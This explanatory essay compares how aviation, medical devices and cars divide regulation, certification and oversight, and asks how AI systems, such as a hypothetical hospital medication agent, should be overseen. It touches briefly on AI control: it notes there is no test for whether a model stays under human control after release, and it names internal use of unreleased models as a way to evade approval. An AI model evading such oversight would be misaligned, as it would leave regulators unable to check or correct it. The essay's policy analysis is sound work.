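# Who should regulate, certify and oversee AI systems, from first approval to withdrawal

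## What has to be checked about an AI system, and who can check it?

Overseeing an AI system means deciding what it must and must not do, checking that it complies, and stepping in when it fails. Countries have long done this for aircraft, medicines and cars. AI systems now drive taxis, draft clinical notes and write software. Many of them run on a general-purpose model that one company trains and many others build into their own products. The model's developer, the product's seller and the product's user can be three separate organisations, and a law written for a single manufacturer may bind only one of them.

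The field has few agreed terms, which makes it hard to debate who should do what. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) opens by warning that people use "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming" (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws) and "assurance" interchangeably.

### Safe and effective, tested and certified

An AI system is safe for a stated use if its risk of harm is acceptable. It is effective only if it delivers its intended benefit in real use, which a good laboratory score does not establish. The research organisation MITRE included both in its description of assurance as justified confidence that a system will "operate effectively with acceptable levels of risk". That wording appears in the *Glossary of Terms* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the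 US Commerce Department.

An AI system can be useless even if it does little damage. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine in 2025. Claude was working as an agent, a system that uses outside tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision. It found suppliers and managed stock, but it lost money, partly because it kept selling metal cubes below cost. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same set-up lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters and gave away a PlayStation. Models have advanced since then, but the result still matters for oversight because the system's success in Anthropic's offices was a poor guide to how it would perform at the Journal.

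An evaluation measures or analyses some property of a model, a system or the organisation behind it. Verification is narrower and confirms one particular claim, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and proposes audits that combine both activities, with an outside examiner working systematically through the evidence, including material the public cannot see. NTIA also keeps the word "audit" for independent evaluations. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, allows for internal audits as well, but under its definition the requirements must exist before the audit starts.

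Certification is a statement by an independent third party that something meets stated requirements. If the manufacturer, or a consultant it hires and controls, makes the statement, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. Accreditation is a statement that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent at a particular kind of checking. A certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee, and it is only as useful as the requirement it covers. For example, an accurate certificate that a software company handles complaints well would not show a hospital whether the company's product gets doses right.

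### Who knows what, and who pays

Eight kinds of body take part. The table shows the usual pattern, though it varies by country. In the EU, for example, member states designate certifiers, usually private ones, as "notified bodies" that assess certain products before sale.

| Actor | What it knows | What it can do | Whose money it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Public complaints and priorities, little engineering | Create duties and regulators | Taxpayers |
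| Regulator | What firms must file, and patterns across firms | Set rules, permit, inspect, penalise, withdraw | Taxpayers, often also the firms it oversees |
| Standards body | Engineering practice, largely through its members | Write requirements, which bind only where a law or contract adopts them | Members and buyers of its standards |
| Accreditor | How certifiers work | Recognise certifiers or drop them | Certifiers, sometimes the state |
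| Certifier | What the client submits, plus its own tests | Issue, suspend or withdraw a certificate | The client |
| Auditor | What the developer lets it see | Report findings for others to act on | Usually the developer |
| Developer | Design, training, known failures | Change, restrict or retire the system | Customers and investors |
| Operator | The people affected, the staff, the local routine | Switch the system on, limit it, switch it off | Its own customers, insurers or the public purse |

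Those at the top of the table hold most of the legal power, while most of the knowledge is held by those at the bottom, though none of them knows everything. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how this knowledge is divided along the supply chain. The firm that trains a model knows its failure modes but not its eventual uses. The firm that adapts the model customises it for the place where harm would occur, but often has less technical skill. Professional users understand their own work best, but may never hear about weaknesses already found further up the chain.

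Many regulators cannot in practice demand the missing information. NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) cites Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who found that many US agencies lack the authority to make firms keep their data, code and models or to subpoena that material, and lack the technical ability to audit it.

ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority. The definition does not mention payment, so an outside certifier can meet it even if all its income comes from its clients' fees. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

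### One medication agent, seven jobs

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys a medication agent from a health-software company, the agent developer. The company rents access to a general-purpose model from a large AI laboratory, the model developer, and adds instructions, a drug database and a connection to the hospital's records. Overnight, the agent reads each inpatient's chart, checks prescriptions against allergies, kidney function and other drugs, and writes orders to change doses. In the morning, a pharmacist gets a list of the changes. Seven jobs need doing for this agent: setting the standard, testing the agent against it, permitting release, operating the agent safely, monitoring it, investigating failures, and ordering a fix or withdrawal.

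Setting the standard means deciding how many wrong doses in ten thousand orders are tolerable, and whether to compare the system with a tired junior doctor or a second pharmacist. In the United States the obvious body to decide is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of August 2026, is expressly not guidance, and it does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the paper does not explain how developers should arrive at the design requirements that determine any pass mark. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that a professional group, the American Medical Association, now asks four questions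 about clinical agents, including what the agent may do and who answers for it. Those questions are useful, but they do not set an acceptable error rate. Nobody clearly has the duty to set one, so the agent developer picks its own.

Responsibility for testing is clearer, at least on paper. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that if the agent is a medical device, the FDA expects the device manufacturer, here the agent developer, to evaluate the finished product. The model developer could voluntarily send the FDA a confidential file about its model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device company would still have to show safety and effectiveness. The agent developer is therefore responsible for a product whose underlying model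 it cannot inspect. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of a company in that position is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model. The hospital also has its own record system, drug list and patients, and what happened with the vending machine at the newspaper suggests that a pass elsewhere may not carry over. It is unclear who must repeat the test on these wards.

Whether an agent needs permission before release depends on its legal classification. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians from the definition of a medical device (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). CITI Program, which runs compliance training, lists drug-interaction alerts as a typical example of software that supports a clinician's decision without driving it. So an agent that only raises alerts could well escape FDA review, while one that rewrites the order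 looks much more like a device. The two might differ only in their settings. Covington points out that the FDA's paper does not settle which generative AI functions count as devices, and the agency allows that some agents may fall outside device regulation. For those agents, the hospital's decision to buy is the last check before they reach patients.

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU's AI Act gives separate duties to whoever provides the model, whoever provides the system and whoever uses the system. Suppose the hospital skipped the software company and adapted a general-purpose assistant for dosing, making it "high-risk" under the Act. The hospital would then legally become the system's provider and take on a provider's duties. The original provider would have to give the hospital technical documentation and known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should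 adapt its system for high-risk use. These high-risk duties start only in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The hospital is responsible for operating the agent safely. It chooses the wards and the drugs, trains the staff and decides who may overrule the agent. This duty is clear enough, but the hospital may lack the means to carry it out. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a user may not know the risks it is supposed to manage: suppliers keep knowledge to themselves, suppliers do not know they have created a risk, or the risk arises only when several firms' components interact. They also warn that people who check an AI's suggestions may start approving them without scrutiny. Our pharmacist, who has three hundred changes to read before the morning round, is in an even weaker position because the agent has already made them.

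Suppose the model developer releases an update that is better at most things but slightly worse at reading one laboratory's kidney results, and over a fortnight several patients get too much of a blood thinner. Monitoring is supposed to catch this, but it is unclear who has to notice the problem. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that such updates can happen outside the system owner's control, so nobody can assume that the system in use is the one that passed the tests. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, monitoring may need to cover the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own. The American Hospital Association, as 24x7 reports, sees gaps in how the present system tracks devices in real clinical settings. The FDA is also considering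 whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which would mean relying more on the task for which responsibility is least clear. Lenz adds that the agency has been reluctant to make that trade in the past, and that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

Investigating the overdoses requires comparing the hospital's charts, the agent developer's instructions and tool settings, and the model developer's version history. The FDA can inspect a device manufacturer, but its authority over a laboratory that sells a general-purpose model is much less certain, and nobody clearly has the duty to collect all these records. A lawsuit might force the disclosure of some of them. Yet *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) treats this kind of chain, in which different companies supply the data, train the model, fine-tune it and deploy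 it, as a gap in liability law, because each company's share of the harm is so difficult to prove. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) finds a further obstacle in health care. Developers and clinicians mean different things by an "agentic" system, which lets each group place the responsibility with someone else.

Power matters most when someone has to order a fix or a withdrawal. A certifier can withdraw its certificate, but in ISO/IEC's vocabulary that revokes a statement and does not remove the product from use. The hospital can and should switch the agent off, and the FDA can act against a device. But the quickest fix may be for the model developer to restore last month's version, and no one in this case clearly has the authority to order that. The developer might also retire the old model for commercial reasons, even if the hospital wants to keep it.

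### Why lawmakers like a ladder

A capability ladder is one way to decide how much checking a system needs. It sorts systems into ordered levels by what they can do, or do unaided, and attaches duties to each level. The FDA's paper contains something close to this. As Lenz describes it, one scale ranks a device's activity, from giving information, through directing an action and acting under a professional's supervision, to acting fully on its own, and a second scale grades the consequences of a wrong output. Legislators like such schemes because checking is expensive and AI is widely used. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) calls it impractical to require certification for every AI system, so some sorting has to come first. A ladder sorts by a property that a developer can estimate before building anything, spares less capable products the heavier duties, and lets a legislature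 write duties for systems that do not exist yet. Industry can accept the approach too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) backs the FDA's two scales, with refinements. The drawback is that a system's duties then depend heavily on its level, which can change after the system is built. The medication agent can move from the bottom of the FDA's activity scale towards the top when somebody lets it write orders.

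### Developers' proof or operators' duty

NTIA received over 1,400 responses when it asked the public in April 2023 how to make AI accountable, according to Nextgov's *NTIA's latest policy recommendations look to improve AI accountability* (2024). Respondents disagreed about where the main burden should fall.

Three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, argued in a passage NTIA quotes that "companies should have to prove their AI offerings are not harmful". They did not want to rely on corporate goodwill, or to leave under-resourced agencies and injured users to prove harm afterwards. A strong form of this requirement is a licence before release, which OpenAI and others supported for future, highly capable models. Engine, which speaks for startups, replied that mandatory licensing would build a "regulatory moat" around the large firms. ICLE, a law-and-economics group, worried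 that requiring permission could delay even the correction of errors in products already on sale, which is a serious objection when the error gives patients the wrong dose.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted regulators to focus on operators because "operators make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society". NTIA, which quotes this comment in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), acknowledges that developers have privileged knowledge and make the critical early choices. But it notes that some risks don't appear before release, and that operators may modify a system or use it in ways its developers never intended. NTIA concluded that the two must share responsibility, with developers telling operators about intended uses and operators reporting actual effects back to developers.

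The same dispute has returned in medicine. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Providers have an obvious interest in that outcome, but they are largely right about testing, since a hospital cannot examine how a developer trained its model. Their argument is weaker about use on the ward, where the hospital alone decides which drugs the agent may handle and how many changes one pharmacist must read.

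Neither camp's rule deals with the update. The developer changed the model without knowing about the kidney results, which the hospital saw without knowing that the model had changed. NTIA's two-way flow of information would help if one party had a duty to send the information and another had a duty to act on it. NTIA left the assignment of those duties to "attention and elaboration elsewhere". Covington reports that in August 2026 the FDA was still asking how a device manufacturer might detect a change in the model underlying its product.

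## How do aviation, medical devices and cars divide the work?

Aviation, medicine and the car industry each assigned these seven jobs differently, decades ago. The table compares US aviation, medical devices in the US and the EU, and US cars. In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. The last row is a judgement, based largely on where each system has failed.

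| Job | US aviation | US medical devices | EU medical devices | US cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | FAA | Congress and FDA | EU lawmakers and standards bodies | NHTSA |
| Test | Manufacturer; FAA and delegated employees check | Manufacturer; FDA reviews | Manufacturer; notified body reviews | Manufacturer; NHTSA spot-checks |
| Permit release | FAA | FDA, except for most low-risk devices | Notified body, except for most low-risk devices | Manufacturer |
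| Operate safely | Certified airline, licensed crew | Hospital and clinicians | Hospital and clinicians | Driver or fleet, under state law |
| Monitor | Airline, manufacturer, FAA | Manufacturer, hospital, FDA | Manufacturer, notified body, national regulator | Manufacturer, NHTSA |
| Investigate failures | NTSB | Manufacturer, FDA | Manufacturer, national regulator | NHTSA, sometimes NTSB |
| Order a fix or withdrawal | FAA | FDA | National regulator | NHTSA |
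| Who pays | Mostly aviation taxes; manufacturer pays delegated staff | Manufacturers' fees and taxpayers | Manufacturer pays notified body | Manufacturer pays for tests, taxpayers for NHTSA |
| Weakest job | Testing changes to an approved design | Setting the standard, where an older device is the benchmark | Monitoring what the factory really makes | Monitoring; for driving software, the standard |

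### Aviation: separate approvals for design, factory, airline and crew

The FAA must first approve an airliner's design. The FAA's *How it Works* describes a seven-phase process that starts when the manufacturer briefs the agency on the proposed aircraft. They agree on which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that it meets them. Ground and flight tests follow. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA either runs the tests it considers necessary or requires the manufacturer to run them. If the results satisfy the agency, it issues a type certificate, which covers the design rather than any individual aircraft.

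The manufacturer needs a production certificate to build copies, and the FAA audits the factory's quality system before granting one, according to its *Production Certificates*. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. The airline must hold a certificate too, and the U.S. Code lets the FAA set minimum safety standards for airlines and limit their crews' working hours. Pilots need individual licences. Every organisation in this chain therefore holds a certificate that the FAA can take away, but the developer of the model behind the hospital's medication agent does not.

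After a crash, the NTSB investigates and sends its recommendations to the FAA, which decides what to do about them. The NTSB doesn't approve aircraft, so its investigators have no earlier approval to defend. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Aviation Programs* (2025) reports that a trust fund financed by taxes on tickets, cargo and fuel supplied 87% of the FAA's funding in fiscal 2023 and 94% in 2024. Passengers and airlines pay these taxes whether or not the FAA approves a given aircraft.

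The FAA doesn't do all the checking itself. According to the FAA's 2020 page *Airworthiness Certification*, its certification service had a little over 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other staff to cover nearly every civil aircraft, engine and propeller in the country. Federal law lets the agency delegate work to a unit inside the manufacturer, whose members are paid by the company but act for the FAA. Under the FAA's *Types of Organizational Designation Authorizations*, such a unit may manage a certification programme, make findings and issue airworthiness certificates, but it may not issue a new or amended type certificate. The FAA insists that it has "never allowed companies to police themselves". The agency does give the final approval to a design, but much of the evidence behind that approval has passed through the manufacturer's employees.

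### The 737 MAX

In March 2017, the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, the twelfth variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, traces how the FAA came to approve a hazardous aircraft.

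The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft carried two sensors that measured the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one. On both flights that sensor gave false readings and MCAS forced the nose down repeatedly, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

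People at Boeing had foreseen parts of this. In 2012 a company test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A delegated reviewer agreed with the plan. In 2015 a reviewer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, and in 2016 a reviewer raised the problem of repeated activation. The committee found no evidence that any of the four reviewers who knew about the simulator result had told the FAA, and the 2016 concerns did not reach the agency either.

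In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign of MCAS that gave it more power over the aircraft at low speed. Hours later, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

Much of this was within the rules. The committee accepts that Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result and that reviewers broke no regulation in some of the cases where they stayed silent. The Department of Transportation inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established procedure, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash. The FAA points out that its own experts flight-tested the control system, including MCAS. That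 is compatible with the finding of an international panel of regulators, reported in Shepardson and Freed's (2019) *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, that MCAS was never evaluated as a complete and integrated function in the documents submitted to the FAA.

Delegation seems to have been only partly to blame. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated reviewers who answered perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. But the committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour and that FAA offices had failed to pass information to one another. Replacing the company's reviewers with civil servants would solve neither problem. AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the international panel as saying that with adequate FAA oversight "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety",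 though the panel found that oversight inadequate in this case.

The operator's part of the system also failed. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and survived by cutting the electrical power to the part that MCAS was moving. The captain logged some of the warnings but not that the crew had used the cut-off switches, so the next crew never learned what had worked.

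Congress changed the law in 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* lists an overhaul of delegation, mandatory safety management systems for manufacturers, a review of how well cockpits suit pilots, and a ban on undue pressure on delegated reviewers. The U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members* sets conditions for anyone a manufacturer has picked as a delegated reviewer since January 2022. Some of the repair is incomplete. The 2020 act required modern crew-alerting systems in newly certified aircraft, but two years later Congress exempted the MAX variants still awaiting approval, in return for two smaller safety improvements across the fleet. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator trials of pilots' reaction times, even during the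 tests to return the MAX to service.

The FAA did take back one delegated task in 2019, when it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for finished MAX aircraft. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks, and because both found comparable production quality, the FAA (2026) returned the whole task to Boeing in July 2026. Alternating weeks was a sensible experiment that other regulators could copy. But it tested how well Boeing inspects finished aircraft, whereas MCAS was a fault in the design. On design, the inspector general's page still lists as open a recommendation to update the rule on changed products to cover new technology in old designs.

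### US medical devices: three routes to the market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and exempts most of the lowest class from review before sale. Other devices have three main routes to market, and each requires the manufacturer to prove something quite different.

The most used route is the 510(k), named after a section of the statute. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, known as the predicate. Both devices must have the same intended use. The new device must also use the same technology as the predicate or, if its technology differs, raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and have data showing that it performs as safely and effectively. Laboratory tests are often enough.

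The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The manufacturer must show that the FDA's general rules, plus any special requirements written for that type of device, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. A successful request creates a new device category, so competitors can then use the 510(k) route, with the first device as their predicate.

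Premarket approval covers the highest-risk products, such as replacement heart valves. The manufacturer must produce valid scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective for its stated use. The FDA normally inspects the factory too, and the manufacturer must submit a further application for later changes that affect safety or effectiveness.

Manufacturers pay the FDA a fee with each application, and taxpayers cover much of the remaining cost. A company that dislikes the FDA's decision cannot apply to a competing regulator instead. After sale, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals have their own reporting duties. The FDA can order a recall, but companies carry out nearly all recalls voluntarily. The FDA has little authority over how doctors use devices.

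The weak point is the standard in the 510(k) route, because a device passes by being equivalent to another product, called its predicate. The US Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that the route could not generally establish that a device was safe and effective, since many of the original predicates were on sale before Congress began regulating devices in 1976 and nobody had systematically assessed them. A new device can therefore qualify through a chain of predicates that leads back to a product that was never systematically assessed. DePuy's metal-on-metal ASR hip replacement reached American patients through a 510(k) without a clinical trial, and the company recalled it in 2010 because too many were failing early.

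### EU medical devices and the PIP implants

In the EU, no public authority reviews most medical devices before sale. The manufacturer determines its product's risk class. For most products in the lowest class, it declares conformity itself. For higher classes, it chooses a notified body and pays it under a contract. The notified body audits the company's quality system and, depending on the class, examines technical files for a sample of products or for each one. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. National regulators designate the notified bodies, monitor products on the market and can order a product's withdrawal.

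Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants under this system to several hundred thousand women around the world. Its approved file described a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone not approved for implants. Its notified body was the German firm TÜV Rheinland. According to the facts set out by the EU's Court of Justice in 2017, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never inspected the company's business records or ordered an examination of the implants. PIP's founder told French police that staff hid the evidence before the auditors came.

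The woman who sued argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the substitution. The court held that the directive then in force gave notified bodies no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, although they had to act once they had evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland could therefore have complied with the directive and still missed the fraud. French courts have since disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was negligent.

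The French regulator uncovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. The FDA had inspected the same factory ten years earlier, because PIP wanted to sell saline implants in America, and had sent the company a warning letter about its manufacturing. These two cases are some evidence for public inspection, though the FDA was looking at another product and did not find the industrial gel. In Britain, a 2012 official review led by the health minister, Earl Howe, blamed deliberate fraud and recommended that the regulator gather evidence on devices from more sources. A separate expert group, led by the NHS medical director, Bruce Keogh, concluded that PIP implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence of a long-term threat to health.

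Since May 2021, the EU's replacement law has required surprise audits at least once every five years and tests on product samples. Experts from the European Commission and other member states now join the national regulator in assessing notified bodies. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body.

### US cars: the manufacturer certifies itself

Under a 1966 federal law, NHTSA writes safety standards for equipment and performance, including brakes, lights and how well a car protects its occupants in a crash. The manufacturer tests its own vehicles, certifies that they comply and labels each one. The federal government does not approve vehicles before sale. NHTSA buys some cars and tests them, collects complaints and crash reports, and investigates suspected defects. If it finds a defect that threatens safety, it can order a recall, and the manufacturer must fix the cars for free.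 States license drivers and set the rules of the road.

This is quick and cheap, and a manufacturer can correct a mistake without waiting for permission. But a defect that no standard covers may be discovered only after people have been hurt and somebody connects the cases. From the early 2000s General Motors sold cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position while driving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM began recalling them in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. In 2007 a Wisconsin police report had already linked the switch to airbags that failed to open. NHTSA had that report but overlooked it. In 2015 the Department of Transportation's inspector general criticised the agency for how it collected and analysed such data.

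Driving software creates a more basic problem, because there must be a standard before a manufacturer can certify against it. In *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation*, a May 2026 interview in The Regulatory Review, Mark Fagan of the Harvard Kennedy School says federal involvement with self-driving vehicles has so far been limited to voluntary guidelines. He wants the federal government both to set the safety requirements and to certify vehicles against them, while the states stay in charge of operation on the road. That would move this part of the car industry towards the aviation model. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would require manufacturers to submit safety cases.

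### An FAA or an FDA for AI

The legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for algorithms" in 2017, arguing that complex algorithms, like drugs, can have effects that are hard to predict or explain in advance. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* notes that many others have made similar proposals since then. The idea was back in the news in May 2026, when *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026) discussed reports that the White House planned to vet frontier models before release.

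*Certified Safe* (2024) gives the most detailed account of approval regulation, under which a firm may not sell a product, and sometimes may not even develop it, until a regulator approves it on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. Its case starts with drugs. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid antibiotic that killed more than 100 people. The company had tested its flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. Congress made companies submit evidence of safety from 1938 and evidence of effectiveness from 1962. *Certified Safe* compares AI in 2024 to drugs before 1938, because developers' tests before release were voluntary, and adds that frontier AI should be fairly easy to put through an approval process. Few companies can afford to train such models, they all develop them in much the same way, and they know far more about them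 than the government does.

Its scheme copies the FAA's type certificate. A developer that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power first needs authorisation. The application includes a timetable, a forecast of the model's capabilities and proof of the developer's security measures. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements for release and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. An approved model gets a document stating the conditions for its release, along with instructions for keeping it safe in use.

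In support, *Certified Safe* cites the FAA's record of two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That figure excludes the 346 people who died abroad in crashes of an aircraft model the FAA had certified, and it predates the January 2025 collision near Washington that killed 67. The record is still good, but airlines, crews, air traffic controllers and crash investigators also contributed to it, and most AI proposals copy only the approval of the design.

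In the best-known academic criticism, *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubt that approval regulation, simply applied, would suit frontier models. They argue, among other reasons, that the regulated product is hard to define, its harms are deeply uncertain, and many different actors build and use it.

An AI model may change every few weeks, whereas a drug remains the same molecule for decades. Regulators do have ways to approve changes to a product. Premarket approval allows supplementary applications, and the FAA amends type certificates, as it did for the MAX, the twelfth variant of a design from the 1960s. But the FAA says that an amended certificate typically takes three to five years, and a leading AI model can be obsolete within one. A regulator would have to let most updates through and stop only the important ones, so someone would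 have to decide which those are. At Boeing, employees with a schedule to meet presented new software as an extension of an old system. The model developer in the medication case would probably also have called its update minor, and in good faith.

It is also unclear what a general-purpose model should be approved for. The FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks for a stated use, and nobody can do that for a system that both writes poetry and adjusts blood thinners. The more persuasive answer is to split the approval. One regulator could test the model for a short list of severe dangers that do not depend on the customer, and others could judge how well each product built on it works. Aviation already splits approval this way, since a type certificate does not entitle anyone to run an airline. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer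 Protection's *SB 813* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed roughly the first half of this approach, calling for an FAA-like body to test frontier models and block dangerous ones. That half alone would do little for a hospital, because a model that has passed tests for help with biological weapons may still get doses wrong.

The shortage of agreed measurements is the hardest objection to answer. *Certified Safe* itself includes writing a complete list of requirements and designing experiments that reliably show a model meets them among its five main challenges. Supporters can reply that drug regulation also began before the science was mature. Congress gave the FDA power over new drugs in 1938, ten years before the British streptomycin trial that helped make randomised trials the norm. But the poison in the 1937 medicine was easy to find once a laboratory looked for it. Some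 dangerous abilities of AI models, such as breaking into computers, can be tested for in that way, but no comparable test exists for whether a model will remain under human control after release.

A regulator with the power to approve but no agreed standard can decide almost anything. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects such a body to fall under the influence of the companies it regulates and to punish those out of political favour. But Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, considers informal oversight worse in some ways. An executive order of June 2026 set up an evaluation process that was officially voluntary. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not enforce that rule, so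 it shut the models down for weeks. Nobody outside knew what had made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Londoño points out that a statutory regulator would at least have to publish its reasons and allow appeals.

Others would rather not require approval at all. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) contrasts the EU's reliance on duties and penalties with the approach of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, which at its best rests on collaboration and technical evaluation. Collaboration has advantages while the science is young, but it depends on companies volunteering what they know, and Boeing failed to do that even with a legal approval process in place. Supporters of strict oversight have doubts too. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) raises the possibility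 that a licensing scheme of the kind Microsoft lobbied for would protect large firms, as the startup group Engine feared.

Approval before sale is also a weaker check on AI than on aircraft or drugs. An aircraft manufacturer earns very little from an aeroplane it is not allowed to sell, but an AI company can use an unreleased model for its own research and software the day training ends. *Certified Safe* lists such internal use among the ways to evade approval, which is one reason its scheme begins before training.

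If governments adopted approval, they would need people able to do the testing. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft and medical software. Public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves where the possible harm to outsiders was severe, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and companies' claims were expensive to verify. Frontier AI meets all four conditions, so the paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, while private auditors under public supervision handle much of the rest. It estimates that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. The comparison does not measure whether these arrangements work. It lists aviation as a regime with heavy public involvement at every stage, from designing the checks to judging the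 evidence, yet the FAA did not understand MCAS until an aircraft had crashed.

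## What goes wrong when a level of autonomy decides which rules apply?

Some capability ladders rank a machine by how much of the work it does without a person. The best-known ones, for cars and medical robots, have levels from 0 to 5. Engineers defined the car levels to give people a shared vocabulary for discussing the technology. Legislators then used the levels to decide which vehicles need a permit, although they are badly suited to that purpose.

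### Six levels for cars, six for medical robots

SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts, first issued the car levels in 2014 and defines them in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. The levels depend on who performs the "dynamic driving task" (steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to what happens there) and who handles the "fallback" (the response when the system fails or reaches the limits of its design). Those limits, called the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and light for which the manufacturer built the system.

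Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, noted that cars had defined levels of autonomy and medical robots had none, and proposed six "to stimulate discussions". They thought some devices had already reached Level 3, but a robot surgeon at Level 5 was still science fiction.

| Level | Car (SAE International) | Medical robot (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does all the driving; the car may warn or briefly intervene | The robot follows the user's commands, as in remote-controlled surgery |
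| 1 | The system steers or controls speed, but not both | The robot guides or steadies a human who keeps continuous control |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the driver watches the road and intervenes | The robot does one task, such as a row of stitches, when a surgeon starts it |
| 3 | The system does all the driving in set conditions; a person must take over when asked | The robot works out strategies; a human selects or approves one |
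| 4 | The system does all the driving in set conditions and handles its own fallback | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision |
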